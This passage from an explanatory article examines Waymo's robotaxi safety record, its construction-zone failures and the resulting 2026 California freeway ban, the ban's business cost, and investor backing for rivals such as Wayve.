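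None of these problems seems large enough to explain a gap this wide. Injury crashes are common enough that 270 million miles gives a good estimate, but deaths are much rarer. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each person killed on the road, so average drivers would have had only three or four deaths over Waymo's distance. One or two deaths more or fewer would greatly change the comparison, so it will take several times as many miles to measure the difference in death rates well.

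Crash rates also leave out bad driving that happens not to hurt anyone, so a fleet can have a far lower crash rate than human drivers and still make mistakes that almost no licensed driver would. Waymo's cars in Austin repeatedly failed to yield to school buses, and federal safety officials opened an investigation. In March 2026 someone filmed a Waymo car blocking an ambulance on its way to a deadly shooting in Austin.

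### Off the freeway

Construction zones caused Waymo the most trouble. In 2016 Google's engineers were still teaching the cars to get through them, and ten years later Waymo had not solved the problem. Federal officials counted 13 cases in April and May 2026 in which Waymo's cars entered construction zones in Phoenix or San Francisco. After similar incidents on freeways, Waymo stopped freeway rides nationwide in May, and in June it recalled thousands of cars for a software fix. It began gradually restoring freeway rides in late July.

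The fix did not work well enough. Three robotaxis drove into an active construction zone on a closed stretch of US Route 101 south of San Francisco, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV* (2026). In another incident, a Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions.

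On November 11 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety." By the time the press reported the order on November 17, Waymo had stopped all driverless freeway rides, including in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. To get the California ban lifted, Waymo has to show regulators that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

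Regulators had good reason to act before anyone was hurt. Workers in a closed lane rely on drivers to stay out of it, and they have little time to move when a car approaches at freeway speed. The company had a good record on other roads, but these workers were still at risk from a fault it had already tried and failed to fix.

The ban was far narrower than Cruise's suspension, which covered every road in California and helped end the company. Waymo kept operating on ordinary streets, where it gives more than half a million rides a week.

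Losing freeway access still hurts Waymo's business because it makes longer trips much slower. A 12-mile trip takes 12 minutes on a freeway at 60 miles per hour and about 29 minutes on city streets at 25. Many passengers would choose a human driver instead, particularly for the airport, and a Waymo car that takes the trip is busy for more than twice as long. California passengers could take freeway rides only from November 2025, so Waymo spent much of the freeway service's first year either without it or gradually restoring it.

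The construction-zone cases also show that rare mistakes become more frequent as a fleet grows. Waymo gave around four million rides in April and May, so the 13 cases came to about one for every 300,000 rides, and a regular passenger would probably never see one. At the same rate per car, a fleet of 20,000 would have about 65 cases in two months, or roughly one a day. To keep the number of incidents from rising, Waymo has to make its cars about five times as reliable in these situations by the end of 2027, just when it plans to add cars fastest.

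Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, thinks people will expect robotaxis to be "magnitudes safer" than human drivers. Politicians can also block a service with a good safety record. In February 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, dropped a proposal that would have let Waymo operate in the state outside New York City, after labor groups and taxi drivers opposed it.

### Money for Waymo's rivals

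Investors are also paying for alternatives to Waymo and Tesla. In July 2026 the British start-up Wayve, whose engineers had argued in 2021 that the industry needed a different kind of software, offered to let employees sell $85 million of their shares. The offer valued the company, whose backers include Microsoft, Nvidia and Uber, at $8.5 billion (Prior, 2026, *Wayve Launches $85M Employee Tender Offer At $8.5B Valuation*). The buyers would get only 1% of Wayve, so its valuation, like the one Waymo is discussing, is only lightly tested.

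Wayve is valued at about a fifteenth of Waymo's valuation, so its investors have more to gain if it catches up. Zoox's advantage is that its owner, Amazon, can fund it with profits from other businesses, as Google did for Waymo.

Uber is the most striking of Wayve's backers, because in 2020 it paid Aurora to take over Uber's own driverless-car unit. Since then it has preferred to work with the companies that build the technology. By 2022 it had made a freight agreement with Waymo, its opponent in court four years earlier, although Waymo's trucking program did not last.

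Uber has a good reason to help several developers at once. If Waymo were the only company with a working robotaxi, it could offer rides only through its own app, or demand most of the fare for rides booked through Uber. Uber could bargain if several suppliers were competing for its passengers, and its stake in Wayve makes such competition a little more likely.
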